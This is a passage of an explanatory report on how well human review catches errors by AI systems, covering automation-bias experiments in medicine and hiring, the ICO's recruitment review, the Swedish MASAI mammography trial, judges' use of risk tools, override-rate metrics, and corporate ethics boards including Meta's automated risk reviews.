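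The least experienced clinicians gained most from the AI and were also the easiest to mislead. Among clinicians without training in sports medicine, accuracy rose from 79.0 to 95.5 per cent. On average, the AI led each of them to correct 36 answers and misled them on four or five. Specialists' accuracy rose from 96.5 to 98.2 per cent, and each corrected about four answers and was misled on one or two. A hospital that used only specialists as reviewers would have the fewest errors but would get the least benefit from the software.

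None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards accepted that the AI had misled them. They had received a warning, seen examples and had a confidence rating on the screen, but they still followed some wrong diagnoses that the AI had marked as doubtful.

### Why catch rates differ so much

Radiologists did far worse in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

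When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 79.7 per cent of the mammograms, and when it was wrong, for 19.8 per cent. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The first figure in each pair also reveals under-reliance, because people who accepted every correct suggestion would have scored 100. The results of both experiments can be turned into the catch rates and false-change rates of the error formula:

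| Reviewers | Outputs wrong before review | Wrong outputs put right | Correct outputs spoiled | Outputs wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, all clinicians | 9% | 67% | under 1% | 4% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% | 36% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |

Human review cut the errors on knee scans by more than half. On the mammograms, the two less experienced groups made more errors than if they had accepted every AI suggestion, and the most experienced group made only slightly fewer. The knee scans had two possible answers, ruptured ligament or not, but the mammogram rating has several categories, so some of the mammogram errors may have been close to the correct rating.

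The way participants were prepared may explain part of the difference. The knee-scan researchers showed clinicians the AI's failures and its confidence, whereas the radiologists learned from the first ten mammograms that the suggestions were reliable. The two experiments also differed in the task, the readers and the software, so nobody can say how much the preparation contributed. An organisation should be wary of assuming that its own reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in a published experiment, even one in the same branch of medicine.

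Experimenters also need the AI to make many errors, so that they have enough to count. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, and on half of them the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. People become less vigilant when errors are rare, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the laboratory. They may also catch a larger share, because someone who uses the same software for a year may learn where it goes wrong, which a person who sees 12 pairs of applicants in an experiment has no chance to do.

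The experiments also lacked the pressures of a job. The clinicians looked for a single injury, had no patient to examine and were not accountable for the diagnosis. The human resources professionals earned about €6 on average. No participant had a queue of cases or a manager who would ask why they had overruled the software. Judging by the interviews on company interests, a real employer could make people less willing to overrule it.

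### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. They compared each combination of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by about a quarter of the usual spread in performance (an effect size of −0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

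The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly greater gains. Adding the AI helped when people outperformed it, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The average result is discouraging for organisations, since most human oversight concerns decisions and organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff.

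Those experiments used older systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) keeps the evidence up to date using AI agents that search for new experiments, screen them and extract the results under a protocol fixed in advance. In October 2026 the average effect was −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the result does not establish that combinations have got worse, but the gap remains after several more years of research.

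A simple example shows why the gap is hard to close. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72 and both are wrong in two. They disagree in the other 26, and the tool is right in 18 of those. A doctor who overrides the tool whenever she disagrees lowers accuracy to 80 per cent. To improve on the tool, she has to make more correct overrides than incorrect ones, but she is right in only eight of the 26 disagreements, and all 26 look to her like mistakes by the tool.

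Under-reliance can therefore do as much damage as automation bias. In a 2024 preprint on medical imaging, cited by In-Mind, Gaube and other researchers concluded that under-reliance does more damage than automation bias.

The result of the knee-scan experiment differed from the average. On their own, clinicians without training in sports medicine were much less accurate than the AI, but with its help they did better than the AI alone. The confidence rating may have helped them judge when to disagree with the AI, though it did not prevent every error.

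Much less is known about chatbots and other systems that give advice in prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes people accept wrong advice more readily, but found no study that tested this directly. Results from experiments with grades and categories may not apply to a recruiter who reads a well-written paragraph on why an applicant is unsuitable.

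### Warnings and accountability

Organisations have many possible remedies for automation bias but little evidence of how well most of them work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) examined published reviews and found that the reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing their effectiveness.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two common messages to reviewers in hiring. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors in the dashboard for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. One group read a warning that the system could make errors, another read that they were responsible for the decision and would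 have to justify it, and a control group received only general information.

The warning made people check more. In the first task, the warned group opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. But the warned group did not choose significantly better. They averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 and 4.46. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly. Telling people that they were responsible did not change how much they checked or how well they chose.

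The control group already got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better. Checking may improve choices, or careful people may both check more and choose better. Replacing a single overall score with separate ratings for each qualification made no significant difference to the choices.

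In older flight-simulator experiments that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, by contrast, people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A written reminder may be too weak to have the same effect, especially on students who have no job to lose.

Seeing a system fail seems to reduce people's reliance on it more than being told that it can fail. In simulated process control, people who had seen the system go wrong during training relied on it less afterwards. To apply this, the hiring company would give new recruiters some badly transcribed recordings before they start. It would also have to check that the recruiters had not simply become more suspicious.

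In flight simulator experiments, crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two people looking at the same screen together can easily accept the same wrong advice, so a company that uses the four-eyes principle should have its reviewers decide separately.

### Explanations, deciding first and withholding the AI's answer

Regulators have encouraged developers to add explanations so that users can spot a model's mistakes. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on a test of this idea. Jabbour and colleagues showed short case descriptions of hospital patients to clinicians in 13 US states. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73 per cent. When the model also displayed an explanation on the image, accuracy fell by 9.1 points instead. The difference of about two points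 could have been due to chance.

Explanations can also mislead people about how a system works. The Joint Research Centre's interface showed a separate grade for each characteristic, and interviewees concluded that the AI just added the grades up. The models did account for how age, income and education interact, but several interviewees thought they were better than the AI at seeing these interactions. The participants' own choices had been no better than chance.

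"Cognitive forcing" designs are meant to make people think before they can use the AI's answer, for example by having them decide first. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* mentions an experiment in which such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Deciding first also takes more time, so the hiring company would probably have to limit it to doubtful cases or a sample.

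Another option is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The knee-scan researchers identified a range of uncertain AI outputs, covering 16 of the 200 scans, and estimated what would have happened if clinicians had read those scans alone. The number of misleading cases would have fallen from 132 to 77, or by 41.7 per cent. But the clinicians would also have lost 27 useful corrections, so total errors would have fallen only from 290 to 265, or by 8.6 per cent. An organisation that reported only the first percentage would greatly overstate the benefit. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the range and tested it using the same readings.

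*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) examined the same idea in simulations. Withholding poor predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but showing every prediction was better when the AI was more accurate. The hiring company could hide the scores of applicants whose recordings have poor sound, on the assumption that a recruiter understands a crackling recording better than the transcription software does. It could check that assumption by having recruiters and the software separately rate 100 poor recordings from applicants whose suitability it already knew.

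## Studies of human review in systems already in use

In 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began asking employers how they use recruitment software. Its report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), concludes that many are probably letting the software make recruitment decisions.

### What British employers believed they were doing

According to the *Introduction* to its report, the ICO chose the employers by searching the web, reading case studies on the websites of more than ten companies that sell recruitment tools, and checking privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions. It then contacted 37 employers covering a range of sectors, tools and stages of hiring. Sixteen explained their process in video meetings and 21 by email. Some demonstrated the software from both the candidate's and the employer's side, and the ICO also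 read documents such as privacy notices and impact assessments.

Most of the employers thought the rules on solely automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO judged that 16 of the 37, or 43 per cent, were probably making such decisions. The ICO looked for likely users of these tools, so this share does not represent British employers in general. It could also be too low for the 37 themselves. Taking part was voluntary, the ICO did not audit the employers, and they knew it might act on serious breaches, so they had reason to describe their checks favourably.

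The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the chapter on human review, describes the usual arrangement in hiring. Software scores each candidate's suitability, and the employer requires hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all of them, but he concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject the candidates.

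Two people who apply for the same job can therefore get very different levels of oversight. This review also misses the errors that hurt applicants most. A manager who reads only the green files may notice that the software has overrated someone, but an applicant whose poor microphone garbled her answers probably has a red file, which the manager won't read. An interview may also reveal that a candidate was overrated, but the company has no similar chance to discover that it wrongly rejected someone.

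The number of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. One recruiter spending five minutes on each would need about 22 weeks. The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour. It tells employers either to give every candidate a real review or to treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The second option may protect applicants better than a glance at a red file. Many of the employers already had a procedure for contesting hiring decisions, but because they believed people were deciding, they had not put the required safeguards in place or properly told candidates about the automation.

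The ICO also rejects the common argument that a process counts as human because managers and psychologists helped to set the weights behind a score. They do this long before anyone applies and cannot change the result for a particular person. But employers don't need a reviewer for simple yes-or-no filters, such as whether someone has the right to work in the UK, because the ICO does not consider the outcome a decision.

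The review covered processes, not outcomes, so it cannot show how many suitable people the employers rejected. Few employers could have supplied that information. Many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, although a few regularly checked the results for bias. All 16 employers have agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations.

Surveys are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent said they did so significantly and 2 per cent reported no oversight. In another government survey, 1 per cent of businesses, and 10 per cent of large ones, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The impact assessment says the figure is low because many systems still involve people. The recruitment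 review casts doubt on that explanation, because employers whose managers approved rejections with little or no scrutiny would also have told a survey that people were checking. In a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, also cited by the ICO, 37 per cent said they had automated rejections entirely.

### A Swedish trial that set the level of review by score

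The MASAI trial in Sweden is a rare test of using a risk score to set the level of human oversight. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI software first rated the mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists then read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others.

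Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the other rules. Radiologists could see the risk score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the scan without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. A radiologist who was unsure could refer the scan to a meeting of two colleagues. If the software failed to give a score, the scan went through the normal procedure. The software flagged about 1 per cent of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

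The score was good at finding the scans that needed attention, as an analysis of the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group shows:

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |

More than half of all the cancers (136 of 244) were in the 490 scans with the extra-high-risk flag.

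The final results come from two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of cancers and readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-year follow-up of the women to find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due.

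| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists made 44.2 per cent fewer readings with AI. At 50 readings an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, this saves about 970 hours.

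The trial mainly tested whether the new procedure raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it did not. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, and Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reported this as a reduction. But the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

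Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Only a little comes from the 11 fewer interval cancers, which appeared later (the rates correspond to about 82 with AI and 93 without). Some of the 76 might never have harmed the women who had them, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues give some evidence against this. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the additional in situ cancers were of the highest grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should show whether the earlier diagnoses reduce the number of serious cancers.

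Although radiologists saw the marks only after a first reading, the researchers wanted the risk score to influence them from the start. They hoped a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high one would make them look more carefully. They were deliberately using the tendency that usually causes automation bias. Doing so did not raise the rate of false alarms, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the software too much once studies have shown it to be safe. AI support also doesn't always help. In a laboratory study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support*, it lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 81 to 75 per cent.

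The trial removed the second radiologist from about 92 per cent of scans and also gave the remaining radiologist a risk score and sometimes marks on the image. Removing the second radiologist may have caused some missed cancers, and the score and marks may have more than made up for them. A hospital that removed the second radiologist but did not show the marks could not rely on these results. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* adds that the trial tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and recorded no data on race or ethnicity.

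Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's programme reduced reading work by 33.5 per cent with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences other than the use of AI may explain part of the gains. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* notes that improvements depend on the AI tool and how a programme uses it.

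A hospital might want to go further and let the software clear scans with scores of 1 to 7 by itself. In the first part of the trial, radiologists would have spent about 600 hours on these scans and found six cancers. They also called back 114 women with scores below 10 because the women had reported symptoms such as a lump. The risk score reflects only the image, so a hospital without radiologists at this stage would need another way to act on symptoms. Lång and colleagues also think leaving the final decision to a radiologist avoids the unresolved legal and ethical questions about AI that reads scans alone.

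The researchers had also decided in advance that a detection rate as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group would count as failure and could lead them to stop the trial. When they reviewed the results after 80,000 women had joined, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

The British employers also let a score determine how much attention each case received, but a radiologist still read every Swedish woman's scan, whereas some low-scoring applicants had no real review. The cancer score also predicts where errors are likely to be missed. A suitability score doesn't, because a bad transcript lowers a good applicant's score and puts them among the people managers don't read about. The hiring company would do better to assign reviewers by sound quality or by the transcription software's confidence in each transcript. It would also need its own way to check the results, since Sweden's cancer registry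 eventually reveals missed cancers, but no employer has a registry of good applicants it turned away.

### Judges and child-welfare staff who overrule the software

Older records from American courts show that judges drifted away from a tool's recommendations. Before a trial, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home or must first post bail, and many judges see a risk score and a recommendation from a tool. Kentucky made such a tool mandatory in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports the findings of law professor Megan Stevenson, who studied the results in 2018. In the months after the change, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger effect for those the tool rated as low or moderate risk. Judges then returned to their old habits, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the increase had disappeared.

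The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* found that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations of tools that both states had adopted to reduce the number of people in jail and prison. In Kentucky, a test in 2011 would have shown a large effect that later shrank by more than half. An agency that tests how its staff respond to a system in the first few months may therefore get a misleading answer.

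Judges also differ greatly in how often they follow recommendations. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, 15 per cent of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. An average for the whole court system would hide this variation. When judges disagreed with the tool, it was often because they gave more weight to a person's criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. In these cases, the judges had a different view of what should count and were not necessarily correcting errors. A court or an employer that finds such a pattern can decide on the right weight once for everyone, so that the outcome depends less on who reviews the file.

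These records make it hard to tell whether the judges were right. The court later learns whether a released defendant returned for trial or was arrested again, but when a judge detains someone whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody finds out what that person would have done. The same problem arises when a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the software recommended. A judge may also expect public criticism for a release that goes wrong but not for an unnecessary detention.

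In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues got around this problem by studying Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help screen calls to a child-welfare hotline. A technical fault had caused the system to display wrong scores for some calls, so the researchers could compare the displayed scores with the scores it should have given. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the details of the call as well as the score, so they had some basis for noticing when a score made no sense. The managers in the ICO's case study could also have read each candidate's answers, but they seldom did so for the red candidates.

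### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

If reviewers rarely override a system, the system may nearly always be right, or nobody may be looking. A moderate override rate is ambiguous too. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which a reviewer overrides 34 of every 1,000 outputs:

| Case | System's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
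| Good system, attentive reviewer | 40 | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Good system, poor judgement | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Bad system, little checking | 200 | 30 | 4 | 174 |

All three companies could report an override rate of 3.4 per cent, but the third leaves 17 times as many errors as the first. The rate counts only the outputs that a reviewer changed, and most of the remaining errors are in outputs the reviewer accepted.

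Rechecking the overrides would expose the poor judgement in the second case, where more than half of them are wrong, but not the problem in the third, where 30 of the 34 are right, almost as good a result as in the first. The company also has to recheck outputs that the reviewer accepted. If a second recruiter examined 200 accepted files without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision, she could expect to find about two errors in the first case, seven in the second and 35 in the third. At five minutes a file, this would take about 17 hours. A sample of 200 would easily identify the third case, but chance variation could make the first two hard to tell apart.

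Other data are easier to collect because the software may already log them, such as whether a recruiter opened a recording and for how long. If she rejected 400 people and played 12 recordings, she did not review most of the files. But playing a recording does not prove that she reviewed it, since it can play while she answers her email. Time records become less useful once managers turn them into a target, because recruiters can meet it by leaving recordings playing.

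Breaking the override rate down by score can reveal the pattern the ICO found. A company might have an overall rate of 5 per cent because its managers turn down many green candidates, even though they reverse almost no red rejections. If the company assigns files at random, it can also compare reviewers. Large differences between reviewers with similar files mean at least some of them are making mistakes or applying different standards, although the comparison does not show which. Differences between judges are harder to interpret, because they may hear different kinds of cases.

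A change in the system can also test whether recruiters are checking its outputs. If a vendor's update makes the transcripts noticeably worse but overrides stay at 3 per cent, the recruiters are probably not checking much. The company would have to measure transcript quality separately to detect the decline. It should not set a target for overrides, because a recruiter who has to reverse 5 per cent of outputs can do so without opening any recordings.

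AI agents create similar records when they ask a user to approve an action, such as running a command or sending a message. A user who approves 98 of 100 requests may have a reliable agent, or may have stopped reading the requests. Users may also be able to approve a whole type of action in advance. Those actions then produce no requests, so refusals could fall because users are asked less often.

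Interruptions measure a different kind of oversight from approvals. A user who lets the agent work without asking, but watches it and stops it when something looks wrong, has moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". To interpret approval rates, a developer or employer would also need to know how many actions the agent took without asking for approval, how often users interrupted it, and how many harmful actions they let through.

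The record should also let someone reconstruct what the user knew at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an auditable chain linking the source data to the agent's recommendation, decision, action and the resulting effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. An auditor could then see that a user approved an email to "all applicants" when the request on her screen did not show that the list included people who had withdrawn. She could not have caught the mistake by reading the request more carefully, but she might have if it had shown the list.

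## Ethics boards and governance staff inside organisations

Other people decide how long a recruiter can spend on a recording and what she sees while she listens. A project team plans the workflow, lawyers check it, a manager pays for her time and, in some companies, an ethics board reviews the project. The board can require more checking than the team proposed, but only if the project is submitted to it and someone has to act on its decision.

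Schuett and colleagues describe five choices a company makes when it sets up an ethics board: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. They wrote for companies that develop advanced AI, and reasoned about the likely effects of each choice without measuring them. Most of their reasoning also applies to a hospital or an employer that buys its AI software.

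### How a board's design affects its power

A board's responsibilities determine which decisions it can influence. It might advise the company's directors, oversee the release of new systems, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles or act as a contact for whistleblowers. Overseeing releases gives it the most direct influence on human oversight, because the company can still change the system or hold it back. The hiring company's board could refuse to approve the software until the company had tested how many garbled transcripts the recruiters notice. A board that only interprets principles relies on other people to apply them. It may decide that fairness requires a person to listen to every recording with poor sound, but this has no effect if team leaders ignore the principles.

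An ethics board's support for risk assessments could reduce scrutiny. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work. For example, the project team might skip its own test of the transcription software because it expects the board to review the project, even though the board has only an hour for the review and sees only the team's summary.

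A board that accepts reports from whistleblowers can learn of cases where human review is only nominal but the records don't show it. A recruiter could report that her manager expects her to review 300 files an hour, although the approved plan allows five minutes for each. Schuett and colleagues consider this role promising but delicate. Employees have to know about it and trust the board, and a badly handled report could leave the whistleblower worse off.

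The legal structure involves a trade-off between independence and information. A contract can oblige the company to follow an external board's decisions, and the board's members can object to a launch without worrying about their next promotion. However, they depend on what the company tells them. Members of an internal board can ask colleagues how the work gets done, so they are more likely to hear about the hourly target. But senior managers can disband an internal board, and its members have less protection if they oppose a profitable project. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would limit their own power. Members of an external board could gain some of the inside knowledge they lack by attending project meetings.

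Whoever appoints an ethics board's members can influence the board for years. Schuett and colleagues think a special committee should often choose the first members, and that a board is more independent if it then chooses their successors. They also argue that a company should not be able to remove members because of what they decide. Otherwise, for example, a manager who finds it too expensive to have a person check every rejection could replace the members who insisted on it.

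They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board that sets conditions on human review also needs someone who understands how reviewers work. Without that knowledge, it might ask for a second recruiter without requiring the two to decide separately. Members also need time. The first ethics board at Axon, a company that makes Tasers and other police equipment, met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. That may be enough to comment on a new product, but not to track software that the vendor updates every month.

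Voting rules can also affect the level of oversight. If a ten-member board needs a two-thirds majority of all its members, seven must vote in favour. When only seven attend, one dissenting vote blocks any decision. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds could bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction on oversight depends on the default. If the hiring company needs the board's approval to launch the software, a deadlock keeps it out of use. If the company can launch unless the board objects, a deadlock means the software goes into use with whatever checks the project team planned.

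A company can bind itself by contract to follow an external board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is liability under it, which a rich company may be willing to accept. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board, for example by the same voting majority. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Some of the boards that Hadley and colleagues heard about could still stop a project. Managers can require the board's approval before any project launches, but they can also suspend that rule when a deadline approaches.

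A board without legal power can publish its objections, or its members can threaten to resign. Both tactics work best when customers or employees care about the issue. They work poorly for routine questions, such as whether a recruiter should check one rejection in ten or one in twenty, because few members would resign over that.

A board needs resources to test what the company tells it. The company may withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. An override rate alone would not show how careful the recruiters are, so someone would have to pay for a recheck of accepted files or a test with planted errors. Direct funding from the company also gives managers leverage over the board. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reduced this leverage over its Oversight Board, which has an annual budget of $20 million, by paying several years' funding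 into a trust in advance. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel costs.

### What became of Google's and Axon's boards

The table shows how some of the best-known boards stood in early 2023, according to Schuett and colleagues.

| Board | Members | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | 8 | Advice | Closed a week after Google announced it in 2019 |
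| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | 11 | Advice | Nine members resigned in 2022 |
| Axon's Ethics & Equity Advisory Council | 11 in the US, 7 in the UK | Feedback on a limited number of products | Announced in late 2022 |
| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | 20 | Advice to the company's leaders | In operation |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Binding decisions on content moderation | In operation |

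Google's council failed because of its membership. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. The council had planned to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions, but it lasted only a week and can hardly have reviewed anything. Its failure shows that careless appointments can end a board, but is little evidence of whether such a council would have changed Google's products.

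Axon's board is more informative because it worked for about three years and published two annual reports. Axon then announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its 11 members publicly resigned over the decision. The board could only advise, and Axon was free to decide without it. The resignations drew attention to the plan but also ended the board's influence on everything else the company was developing. The council that replaced it comments on only some products.

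An internal committee can influence decisions without being independent of the organisation. According to DeepMind, its Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, but there is no comparable record of projects where the committee's advice was not followed. Microsoft's AETHER Committee invites engineers to its working groups, which should help its members understand the systems they discuss. A list of its members and meetings would not show how often its advice led Microsoft to add a human check or abandon a use.

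Schuett and colleagues found only one board with the power to make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board. It can overturn the company's decisions on what people may post, but not its decisions to launch new features or algorithms. Meta's own staff review those launches, and the company has changed how they do it.

### How Meta automated its product reviews

In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents that the US broadcaster NPR had obtained. Until recently, people had carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, which cover risks such as harm to children and the spread of false information. Risk assessors had to approve an update before product teams could release it to billions of users. Meta now planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments.

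Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system. The decision lists the risk areas and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself must verify that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, for instance when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

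Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy, because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people kept a check on it.

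Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in a public discussion with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, but he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. As he described it, people write down the rules they would otherwise have to remember, such as when a product must delete data, and the system applies them. Anything the system flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person. The process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security.

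The two accounts disagree more about what counts as a human decision than about the facts. Sherman's main argument that humans remain in control is that people wrote the rules. The ICO rejected a similar argument from British employers who had helped set the weights behind their hiring scores in advance. It was applying data protection law to decisions about individuals, not to product reviews, but Meta's rules have the same weakness, because the people who wrote them cannot consider features not yet proposed. The rules will work well for predictable questions, such as how long to keep a user's location data, but are less suited to identifying harmless-looking changes that could help strangers contact children.

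In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100 (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, explained that technology could now handle routine processes (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Meta had earlier insisted that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human review. The cuts may have affected only routine work, but they left fewer people to do manual reviews if the automated system missed too much.

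Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. By March 2026, AI did a first pass in most cases, according to Protti (2026) in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, and the goal was to make manual processes the fallback. The AI fills in forms, points out legal requirements and scans for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Experts check its work for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

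Earlier warnings help because a team can change a design more easily before building the product. Automation may also make reviews more consistent. Protti says that outcomes improved, but gives no figures for how many projects the reviewers changed or stopped, before or after automation, or for how often the AI missed a risk. He also does not say whether experts check every first pass or only a sample, which greatly affects the level of oversight.

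The most serious errors are likely to be risky projects that the questionnaire classifies as routine. Experts who concentrate on new and high-impact cases will not see them, much as the managers in the ICO's case study did not read the red files. If a company reviews 20,000 projects a year, automates 90 per cent of the reviews and misses a serious risk in 1 per cent of the automated cases, it misses 180 risky projects. A random audit of 300 automated cases would find three of them on average, and there is about a 5 per cent chance that it would find none, even if the auditors recognised every serious risk they saw. Meta audits automated decisions, but the value of the audit depends on how many cases it covers and whether the company picks them at random. Canada's federal government requires outside experts to check the answers to its questionnaire for systems at level II and above.

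Meta's announcement made an exception for the European Union, where its Irish headquarters would keep responsibility for decisions about products and user data. The EU has stricter rules for online platforms, so the exception suggests that regulation can preserve a layer of human review that a company would otherwise remove. The announcement does not show how much of the review in Ireland is manual.

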